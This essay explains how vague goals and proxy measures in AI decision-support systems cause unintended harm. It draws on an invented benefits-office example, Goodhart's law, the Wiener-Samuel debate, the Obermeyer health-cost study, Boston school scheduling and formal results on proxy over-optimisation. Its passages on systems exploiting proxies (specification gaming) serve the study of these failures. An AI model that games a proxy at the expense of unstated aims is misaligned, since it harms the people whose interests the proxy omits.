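# Vague goals and unexamined AI recommendations: how unintended consequences arise and when human review fails to stop them

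## How a vague goal turns into a harmful decision

Benefits offices, hospitals, planning departments and companies use AI systems to advise on decisions such as which claim to examine first, which patient to call back, and which of several plans to follow. A person gives the system a goal, the system searches for an answer that scores well against it, and someone accepts or rejects the answer. Unintended consequences can arise when the goal leaves out something its author cares about, the answer comes at the expense of that thing, and the organization acts on the answer before anyone notices.

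This can happen without a computer. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, give the example of "check-the-box" training. Senior managers want staff to understand a topic, so they require every employee to attend a session once a year. Employees attend but mostly ignore it, so every team complies and hardly anyone learns anything. An AI system searches for ways to comply faster and more widely than people do.

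### From aim to adoption

Six steps lie between what people want and what finally happens to somebody.

1. The *aim* is what the people in charge want, including the parts they never write down.
2. The *objective* is the quantity or instruction that the system actually works to satisfy.
3. *Optimisation* is the search among possible actions or plans for the one that scores best on the objective.
4. The *recommendation* is the output (a score, ranking, flag, plan or text) that a person or office may adopt or reject.
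5. *Human review* is a person's examination of the recommendation before it takes effect.
6. *Adoption* is the moment when the office acts on the recommendation, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

People rarely state their goals completely. An *underspecified*, or vague, goal leaves out things its author cares about, so several different behaviours can satisfy it. This usually does little damage between colleagues, because a clerk told to "clear the backlog" already knows much of what the office would never accept. An AI system works from the objective it is given, which is very often a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, the cost of a patient's care may stand in for how much care the patient needs.

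Rudner and Toner describe the first half of this chain in slightly different terms. Their "ideal specification" is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, for instance that a robot should move a mug across a room within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The "design specification" is what the designer manages to build in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. The "revealed specification" is what the robot then does. Rudner and Toner give several reasons why the design specification falls short of the ideal: complicated goals are hard to express in simple equations, systems struggle to learn objectives that take many decisions in sequence, and designers fail to foresee some situations. Their scheme ends with the system's behaviour, which is enough for a robot because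 the robot can break the mug itself. A recommendation does no harm until a person or an office adopts it, so the chain here has two more steps.

### An invented example: the backlog

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 open claims, and its director asks an AI system to "reduce the backlog". The system's objective becomes reducing the number of open claims. A full decision on a claim takes a caseworker two hours. Closing a claim for a missing document takes five minutes, and 400 of the files are missing one.

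Deciding those 400 claims properly would take 800 hours of work, while closing them would take about 33. Either option lowers the count by 400, because the objective doesn't distinguish a claim that ended in a payment from one closed because of a missing payslip. So the system recommends closing all 400. The office adopts the recommendation, and the count falls to 600.

Of the 400 closed claims, 250 came from eligible people. They lose income they were entitled to, and they apply again. Once all of them have reapplied, the count rises to 850, so the reported fall of 40 per cent shrinks to 15 per cent and the office must open 250 files a second time. The lost income is a *side effect*, meaning a change that the objective does not mention and that the people affected care about.

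A manager who looks only at the count in the week after the closures sees a success. A second indicator, such as the average age of open claims, might not help her much. If the office dates a claim from the day of application, returning claimants start again at day zero, so the average will probably improve too. The figure of 600 is a correct count of open claims on the day she reads it, and nobody has falsified anything and no software has malfunctioned.

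### Goodhart's law

The office wanted more people to have an answer, and judged this by the number of claims in its pile. That worked as long as claims left the pile mainly because a caseworker had decided them. Once the office made shrinking the pile the goal, claims began to leave it another way, and a smaller pile no longer meant that more people had their answer.

Economists and managers call this pattern *Goodhart's law*. Its best-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of research terms, attributes that sentence to Strathern (1997), who was writing about audit in British universities. Charles Goodhart had stated the idea earlier, in a 1975 paper on British monetary management, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Central Banking quotes him as writing that any observed statistical regularity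 "will tend to collapse" once people rely on it to control something.

Goodhart's own wording is safer to use than the popular version, in which the measure itself is the problem. He wrote that a regularity, meaning a relation between two quantities, tends to break down. The backlog count still accurately measures how many files are open, but it is no longer evidence of how many people the office has served.

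The law also applies where there is no dishonesty, or even no human being. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin began hiding litter in a corner of its pool and tearing off small pieces, each of which earned it a fish. The number of pieces was presumably a fair measure of tidying until the dolphin's reward depended on it. The law by itself describes only the tendency of a proxy to drift from the aim under pressure, but there is some mathematical work on how far a given proxy can drift and under how much pressure.

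### Two faults, four combinations

The benefits office made two mistakes. Its objective left out that eligible people should keep their income, and it adopted the recommendation without a check that could have found the omission. The damage took both mistakes, but an office can fix either one and still have the other.

A clear goal can still lead to harm when nobody checks the system's recommendations. The director now asks the system to reduce the number of people waiting for a decision, to count a claim as finished only when the claimant has a decision on eligibility, and never to close a file over a document that the office could still request. The mass closure no longer counts as progress. But if the system reads monthly pay as weekly pay on thirty payslips, it may recommend refusing thirty people who qualify. Those refusals are wrong even by the standard of the objective, and they will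 be sent out if nobody reviews them. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm because it fails in some way unrelated to specification, or because its designers are malicious or indifferent. They call a close match between what people want and what the system does "necessary but not sufficient".

When the goal is clear and a reviewer checks the output, she has something definite to compare it with. She opens a payslip, sees the word "monthly", and corrects the refusal. This is the best of the four positions, but errors can still get through. If the employer printed the wrong figure, the system and the reviewer will both rely on it.

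The vague goal with no check is the case of the 400 closures.

The remaining case is a vague goal with a check, where offices are most likely to feel safer than they are. Suppose the director has a reviewer confirm each closure before it takes effect. She checks all 400 files for the document, finds it missing from every one, and approves every closure. She would stop a closure if the document were in the file, so she is not *rubber-stamping*, which means approving recommendations without an examination that could change the result. But she is checking against the same incomplete goal that the system used, so 250 eligible people still lose their income.

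Her review could have helped only if she had known the missing aim and been able to see that it was under threat. A temporary worker who has heard only that the office wants files closed has no reason to object to a closed file. An experienced caseworker knows that eligible people should keep their income, but if her screen shows only a claim number, a date and the words "document missing", she cannot tell that the claimant is probably eligible. If the screen also shows the claimant's earlier award and a note that the office itself lost the document in March, she has grounds for an *override*, a reviewer's decision to depart from the recommendation, whether or not that decision is correct. Whether she overrides it also depends on other things, including her time, her authority and *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary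 evidence.

A single question about the plan as a whole, such as what these 400 people would live on next month, would have been more useful than 400 separate checks for a missing document. Rudner and Toner suggest asking what objective the system has been given and what perverse behaviour optimising for it might encourage. Somebody could have asked both questions before the system ran. In the benefits office, answering the second means listing the ways a claim can leave the pile: payment, refusal and, as anyone who has worked there for a month would know, closure for a missing document.

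The director could not have written a complete goal, because nobody can list everything that people in an office would mind losing. Clarity is a matter of degree, and in practice a clear goal is one that is clear about whatever the likely shortcuts would damage. Rudner and Toner worry most about omissions that never show up in testing and become apparent only over a long time or at large scale.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

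A short dispute in the journal *Science* raised many of these issues before any office had such a system. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against the belief that people can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing can come out of it that people have not put in. His example was the checkers programs developed at IBM, which reviewed past games to adjust the weights they gave to features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Their designers could in principle work out why a program played as it did, but they might manage this only long after the game, when criticism could no longer prevent anything.

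Wiener also argued that having the power to stop a machine is not enough, because people may lack the information they need to know when to use it. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but no longer send signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand up. In his industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another example, a machine trained on war games wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices the survival of the nation. He concluded that when an action is too fast and too irrevocable for anyone to intervene, people need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

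Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, replied that September. In the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. In the version printed in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he states his disagreement with Wiener explicitly, with the words "Wiener to the contrary".

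Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962), and he was still complaining of people "flaying the computer for man's failings" in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers (Samuel, 1981).

Samuel had the stronger argument about where harm comes from. The 400 closures follow from the director's words and the state of the files, not from any will of the machine's own, so a manager who blames the algorithm is blaming the wrong party. Denying that machines have a will is also a fair reply to the part of Wiener's article that, following the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, describes machines coming to dominate their makers. But it doesn't answer the bottle factory example, in which the owner goes bankrupt even though the factory has no will.

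Samuel conceded most of what Wiener needed for his argument when he wrote of subsidiary intentions. Taking income away from 250 eligible people was "derived", by rule, from the instruction to reduce the backlog, yet nobody in the office intended it. The phrase fits systems that learn from data even less well. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool came to give lower ratings to résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", though no programmer specified that rule. The disparity was in Amazon's own hiring, so Samuel could rightly have answered that people had put it there, but the engineers still needed several months to discover it.

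Wiener was right about time and information, although his evidence was thin: one real machine that played a board game, plus hypothetical cases and fables. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, still credits him with locating the danger in the difficulty of aligning a machine's purpose with actual human preferences. He probably made too much of speed. The bottle factory took months to ruin its owner, and it did so because he learned about sales late. The manager who watches only the backlog count is in the same position, with full authority to stop the closures but no sense that anything is wrong.

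She has one advantage over the factory owner, which is that a recommendation has no effect until somebody adopts it. The office could have closed twenty of the claims, waited a month and counted how many people applied again. With five wrongful closures in every eight, it could have expected about twelve of the twenty to reapply, while the other 380 claims were still open.

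## Choosing what the system will measure

The benefits office counted open claims because its database could readily produce that number. The database did not record whether eligible people still had an income. Most organizations that commission a system similarly start with a broad aim, such as helping the sickest patients, and records collected for billing, payroll or legal reasons. Someone has to decide which records to use as a measure of that aim before any software can search for an answer.

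When a system learns from past cases, choosing what it will measure means choosing a *label*, the column of data that the model learns to predict. When a system searches for a plan with several aims, it means setting *weights*, numbers that fix how much of one aim the system may trade for another. An office that writes its goal in prose for a language model makes the same choice in words. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) describes algorithmic decision support as "a series of largely unspecified human decisions" and warns that data never fully represents reality, because people record only parts of it. These decisions often settle the result before anyone trains a model. A more accurate model predicts the label more closely, so if the label is a poor stand-in for the aim, the model misses the aim more consistently.

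### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial software to identify the patients who should be enrolled. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. Outsiders usually see only a commercial system's outputs, but these researchers also had its inputs, the label it was trained to predict and the later health records of patients at a large academic hospital.

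The aim changed twice before it became a label. Health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can look up that benefit, because it is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it, so the health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. To measure need, the developers chose the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs but not race, to predict those costs.

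This was a reasonable choice because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs carefully, and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

However, a bill reflects the care a patient received, which may be less than the patient needed. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although every patient in the sample had insurance. Black patients had fewer specialist visits and operations, and more emergency care and dialysis. The researchers point to several likely causes, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients. Cost data can't show whether a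 patient with no specialist bills needed a specialist.

The researchers compared the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. When the researchers compared costs instead, the gap nearly disappeared. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The software predicted cost, as it was designed to, about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who tested it only on cost would have passed it.

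The study's best-known figures come from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A new label is unlikely to produce as large a change, because the simulation used knowledge of how ill people turned out to be, which no predictive model has.

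A second experiment shows more clearly what a different label can do. The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows who was in each model's top 3 per cent of patients and what that group accounted for.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
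| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Someone could defend any of these labels. Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions reduces the spending that the top group accounts for by about a quarter, increases the illness it accounts for by about 40 per cent, and nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group.

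Doctors reviewed many of the scores, but this made little difference. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received background from the patients' records and were asked to consider enrolment. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9 per cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were not solely responsible for the result. Still, their review did far less to raise the share of Black patients than a better label could have.

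After finishing the analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that national dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the model's label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent, but this result came from existing records. The improved version was still a plan for a future round of development, and the study doesn't show what happened to any patient under it.

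The health measure counts a chronic condition only after someone has diagnosed it. If Black patients see doctors less often than equally sick White patients, counting diagnoses probably understates their illness too, and the true gap may be larger than the study found.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and asked how an organization could have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label, because cost is measured well and is a reliable guide to how much care people use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the model's inputs for the same patients. When the label is distorted, the choice of risk factors also matters. For instance, distance from a clinic could improve predictions of cost while revealing very little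 about illness, so adding it could make the scores a worse measure of need.

### Boston's school start times

The health-care tool had one label. Boston's plan for its school day had several aims at once, and they conflicted.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) is the designers' own account of the attempt to change when the city's public schools start. Under a 1990 policy, most schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools in a morning. The policy also required schools to rotate through the three slots every five years, but the district never enforced this. By 2017, elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start early. Early starts deprive teenagers of sleep, and the American Academy of Pediatrics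 recommends that their schools start no earlier than 8:30. Transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

The designers, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first redesigned the bus routes. They found a way to run them with 530 buses instead of the 650 that the district's manual planning had needed. The district cut 50 buses in the first year and saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district had used the routing algorithm for two years in a row.

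Start times were harder to set. The designers' model estimates how easily the same buses could serve each pair of schools at each pair of possible start times. The software then changes the times of a few schools, keeps the change if it improves the total, and repeats until no such change helps. A district can add other objectives to that total, and Bertsimas and colleagues say districts have to balance objectives including student health, special education, and the schedules of parents and staff. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, had a target for one of these. In Campus Safety Magazine's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*, he says he believes the district can get up to 80 per cent of its high schools to start after 8 o'clock.

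The choice between schedules that are good in different ways depends on the weights. Suppose one schedule saves ten more buses than another, while the other suits an extra 5 per cent of families. If one bus counts as much as 1 per cent of families, the first schedule wins by ten to five. If a bus counts as much as 0.4 per cent, the second wins by five to four. Calculation cannot determine which weight is right, so Bertsimas and colleagues trace a curve of schedules running from fewer buses to greater satisfaction, with each point representing a choice of weights, and leave the choice to the district. At the end of the curve with the fewest buses, Boston could have managed with 450, but even a slight rise in satisfaction needed many more.

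In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a reform that put student health first, and the district published a new start time for each school. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), a news explainer, reports that 84 per cent of the 125 schools would change their start times. The share of high school students starting after 8 o'clock would rise from 27 to over 94 per cent, and officials promised to put the savings back into classrooms.

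Parents protested. When each bus serves several schools in a morning, moving high schools out of the early slot means moving other schools into it, so later starts for teenagers also meant new hours for younger children. According to a second-hand summary by Best Practice AI, many Black and brown families would have been worse off, even though the district wanted to reduce inequity. Chang withdrew the schedule on 22 December. In his letter, quoted in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), he maintained that the plan would have supported academic success, but conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules" than the district had intended.

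The designers describe this more gently. Their abstract, written more than a year later, ends with the unanimous vote and leaves out the withdrawal. In the body of the paper, they write that the start times "are being reviewed at the request of parent groups".

Chang's letter is the best evidence that the weights were at fault. The district had asked parents which start times they preferred, but not how much a change would disrupt their lives. A parent might prefer 8:00 to 9:30 in principle and still have a job, a childminder and an older sibling's school that all fit around 9:30. A schedule that changes start times at 84 per cent of schools causes that disruption almost everywhere. Still, different weights might not have rescued the plan, because its savings depended on changing start times at many schools.

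Slides from Boston Public Schools report that the district's consultation included survey answers from the parents of about 7,500 students and from about 2,100 staff, as well as in-person meetings. But the district asked about start times in general, and most families could not tell how the plan would affect them until they saw their own school's new hours. Bertsimas and colleagues also show that survey response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. A satisfaction score built on those answers has much the same flaw as the cost label in health care, because people with less access show up less in the data.

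Any fairer distribution of start times takes good slots away from some families, and those families had every reason to object. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when districts change times piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may gain most. Withdrawing the new schedule left the old times in place, along with the inequities the designers had documented, so the protests alone don't prove that the new schedule was worse for the city as a whole.

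The consultation seems the most likely cause, mainly because of its timing. The district settled the trade-offs before the people affected had seen a concrete schedule. The real argument over the weights therefore took place in public in the weeks before Christmas, when people could only accept or reject a finished plan. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* draws a similar lesson. The contrast with the bus routes also supports this reading. There, the software had to stay within limits on the things families would have noticed, such as walking distance and time on the bus, and nobody had to rearrange a working day.

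Two of the designers later took a different approach in San Francisco. According to the Darden School of Business, they and a colleague generated thousands of reasonable schedules and built interactive tools that policymakers used to compare them. The district chose new start times for 2021–22 and saved more than $5 million in bus costs. That is encouraging, although San Francisco also had a law requiring later starts, which must have made the change easier to defend.

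### Judging a decision by one outcome

An incomplete list of aims can also distort the evaluation of a system. An organization gives the software an unfair advantage if it compares the software's choices with those of its staff but counts only the outcome the software was built for.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law requires them to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers built a model of that risk from the records of 758,027 defendants. They estimated that if courts released the lowest-risk defendants first, they could reduce failures to appear by 24.7 per cent with the same number of releases, or jail 42 per cent fewer people with no rise in failures to appear.

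But the judges may have had other things in mind, such as violence, racial equity or a defendant's job. The software might then do better on missed hearings while the judges did better on everything else they cared about. The researchers call this problem *omitted payoff bias*, the error of judging a decision by one outcome when the decision-maker properly cares about several. Suppose a new release rule prevents ten missed hearings and costs thirty more people their jobs. The rule reduces missed hearings, but it is an improvement overall only if a missed hearing is worse than the loss of three jobs.

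Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this bias by measuring the other outcomes where they could. Ranking defendants by the risk of missing court would also have cut re-arrests by 11.1 per cent, re-arrests for violent crime by 15 per cent, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 per cent. This type of evidence is strong because an option that does better on every outcome that matters is preferable however those outcomes are weighted. The result on race was slightly worse at first, with members of minority groups making up 90.1 per cent of the people jailed under the model's ranking, compared with 88.9 per cent under the judges. When the researchers required the model not to exceed the judges' figures, almost all of the reduction in crime remained.

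Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, so they tested those aims indirectly. In a Philadelphia experiment from 1981, researchers gave eight of sixteen judges guidelines based on statistical predictions, and those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This is the weakest step in the argument. Judges might also follow guidelines because they are official, or out of automation bias, and then their compliance would be weak evidence that the guidelines covered everything that mattered.

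Human decisions can also be flawed. Courthouse News reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The word "properly" in the definition also excludes aims that the law does not allow. If the law allows a judge to consider only the risk of flight, a judge who also weighs a defendant's job may be humane, but she is pursuing an aim that the legislature deliberately left out.

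The same bias can hide a failing. Another Boston algorithm, which assigns children to schools, reduced the average distance they travelled. Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm “Diminished Integration” at Boston Schools, a Report Found* describes an evaluation that looked beyond distance and found that the algorithm had reduced integration.

### Comparing candidate proxies

An organization can do much of the work with a spreadsheet before it buys or builds anything. Suppose the benefits office now wants to decide its most urgent claims first. It has 1,000 open claims, and its caseworkers can handle 100 this week.

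1. The office lists everyone the system will affect and what each of them would miss if it went wrong. Claimants would miss rent money, caseworkers would miss time for difficult files, and a local food bank would notice a surge in visitors. People who deal with claimants every day should help write the list, since they know about harms that never reach the database.

2. It ranks the same claims under two or three candidate proxies. One ranking might use the age of the claim, another the household's reported income. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) suggests that such comparisons need not be large. Its authors tested their method for choosing between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions on 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available, and report that this was enough to identify the least biased label.

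3. Caseworkers read the files on which the rankings disagree. If 55 claims appear in both lists of 100, then 45 appear only in the first and 45 only in the second, which leaves 90 files to read out of 1,000. The caseworkers may find that 30 of the low-income claims look recent only because they come from people whose earlier claims the office closed over a missing document. The age of a claim then turns out to measure the office's own past mistakes.

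4. Someone with the authority to do so settles the trade-offs in writing. The note should name what the office is giving up and for what, for instance that claims from households with no income go first even if the average wait rises by four days. Neither the analyst nor the supplier should make this choice by default. In Boston, a note of this kind might have stated how many extra buses the city would pay for to keep a young child's start time within half an hour of the old one.

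Two proxies can produce similar rankings because they share a distortion, so agreement between the rankings is limited evidence that either proxy is accurate. Medical costs and recorded diagnoses, for example, can both depend on whether a person gets to a doctor. It helps to include at least one proxy from a different source, such as a blood test or a short interview.

The list of harms will never be complete, just as the director's goal could not be, and there are proofs of how badly an incomplete objective can turn out under heavy optimisation. But somebody already knew about many of the serious omissions. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had recognised for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. If one of those researchers had helped draw up the list, it would probably have included this problem.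 The third step also turns up problems that nobody thought to list, because a caseworker can see that a particular family is in the wrong place in the queue without knowing what was left out. A small pilot can catch some of the remaining problems.

The more serious danger is that people will stop looking for harms that aren't on the signed list. Once a director has approved the trade-offs, a reviewer may assume that anything not mentioned doesn't count. The note should therefore also specify who can add to it and how a caseworker who finds a new kind of harm can get the ranking changed.

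## Predicting what optimisation will sacrifice

Even without a complete list of harms, an office can make a fair guess at what optimisation will damage. Increasing one quantity takes time, money or space from other uses, so the things most at risk are those that need the same limited resource but are not included in the objective.

### Four aims and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. People care about L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. Limited resources stop them from having as much as they would like of everything, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The system then keeps changing the world in any feasible way that raises the proxy.

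Their example is a platform that ranks content for its users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the platform's value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

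Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares already total 100, the maximum allowed, so no attribute can rise unless another falls. The table shows what happens if the system raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally to stay within the limit.

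| State | Proxy (first two attributes) | True value (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Because the limit applies to squares, the trade-off steadily worsens. At the start, giving up a small amount of diversity frees enough room to gain about seven times that amount of revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and the value of 20 is the highest the budget allows. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the platform gives up seven units for each unit it gains. The last step raises the proxy by about 1 per cent and removes all the remaining diversity and well-being.

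The proxy rises at every stage, and the only hint of trouble is that its gains become very small.

Which things the designer includes in the proxy matters as much as how many. If the designer had included diversity and well-being instead, the value would have fallen from the first step, because the platform already had plenty of both.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little further to raise the proxy, so the search would not be over. The result may still be tolerable, depending on what the minimums are.

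Theorem 2 gives the condition under which loss is unlimited. For any level of value, however low, the search will end up below it if an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor, whichever attributes the proxy mentions and whatever search method the system uses. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a *compact* set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason, since each further unit of revenue adds less value and requires giving up more of something else.

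The platform cannot illustrate unlimited loss, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the theorem's conditions. Under a limit on squares, a negative amount counts toward the limit just as a positive one does, so pushing anything below zero doesn't improve the search's result, and the value stops falling at 14.1. Unlimited loss requires a quantity that can keep getting worse, such as debt or waiting time.

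Many real settings break the conditions:

- Some quantities have a floor that isn't very low. A library cannot open for fewer than zero hours, and the benefits office could wrongly close at most the 400 files that lacked a document. This caps the total loss, but the floor may still be terrible for the people who reach it. A family's floor is no income at all.
- The theorems assume that lowering an unmentioned attribute always frees something for the proxy. Often it doesn't. An office can't decide claims any faster by letting its waiting room get dirty, so optimising for speed puts no pressure on the waiting room.
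- Gains can sometimes pay for losses. If a city can use the money a plan saves to repair whatever the plan damages, and the savings don't lose their worth as they grow, further optimisation may remain worthwhile.
- The system in the model pursues one fixed proxy to the very end, while an office that picks from a list of six plans and reviews the choice in the spring applies much less pressure.

A proxy that takes account of every attribute can still be unsafe, because it can get some of them wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism by the philosopher Neth (2026), who finds the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell result insightful but points out that it covers only proxies that omit attributes altogether.

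In a railway example from Cross and colleagues, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which allow four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. Suppose a system assigns the same values to the first three but 1.0 to the crash. It agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it will choose the crash. Twenty switches allow more than a million settings, and the system could still act on a single wrong value among them. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect, any misspecification at all makes a system of this kind possible. The proof shows that such a system could pass the test, but not how likely one is. The more outcomes people would accept as perfect, the more errors the test can tolerate.

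### The best of 10,000 plans

Errors in a proxy's scores can also mislead an office. Suppose software scores many plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error. Value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they are equally spread out, on average half of any high score is error.

The best of 100 plans will score about 3.5 and have a true value of about 1.8, while the best of 10,000 will score about 5.4 and have a true value of about 2.7. The gap between score and true value grows from about 1.8 to 2.7, but the larger search was still worth doing because it found a better plan. The office would overestimate that plan's value if it budgeted for 5.4 instead of 2.7.

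If every score is equally noisy, halving them all corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. Noisier scores need to be reduced more, so the ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a novel plan scores 3.0 with an error of the usual size, while a familiar plan scores 2.4 with an error half as spread out. The best estimates of their true values are 1.5 for the novel plan and 1.9 for the familiar one. A large search tends to turn up plans that are hard to score accurately.

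All this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, where very large errors almost never happen. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution they are rare but not negligible. Suppose that in one plan in 1,000 the software counts an annual saving as a monthly one, which adds 20 points to the score. A search through 100 plans will usually include no such error, and the winner is worth about 1.6 on average. A search through 10,000 will include about ten, and those plans will take the top places. The winner then scores about 22 but is worth only about 1.1, less than the winner of the smaller search.

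Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If errors in the scores are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as an office raises the score a plan must reach, the expected value of the qualifying plans falls back to the average of all plans. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the expected value of the qualifying plans keeps rising.

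El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They find that the correlation between score and value among the top candidates fades extremely slowly when errors are normally distributed, but turns negative with some heavy-tailed errors, so that a higher score among those candidates indicates a worse plan.

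They also offer a rough rule for such cases. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, an office should not select more narrowly than about the top half of candidates. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and picking the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule should be treated as a warning rather than a standard. In another of their cases, where true value is heavy-tailed as well, harm appears only when someone selects about one candidate in four million.

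A good correlation in past data is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to optimise. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, a recommendation system serves a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown. The measure underestimates the drift, but its correlation with true satisfaction is still 0.8. Of 100,000 versions of the system, the one that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, has a true value of 986, although a version with a true value of 56,539 was available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the model is too simple to be compelling evidence about practice, but many public services have similar feedback, because people change their behaviour in response to what an office does.

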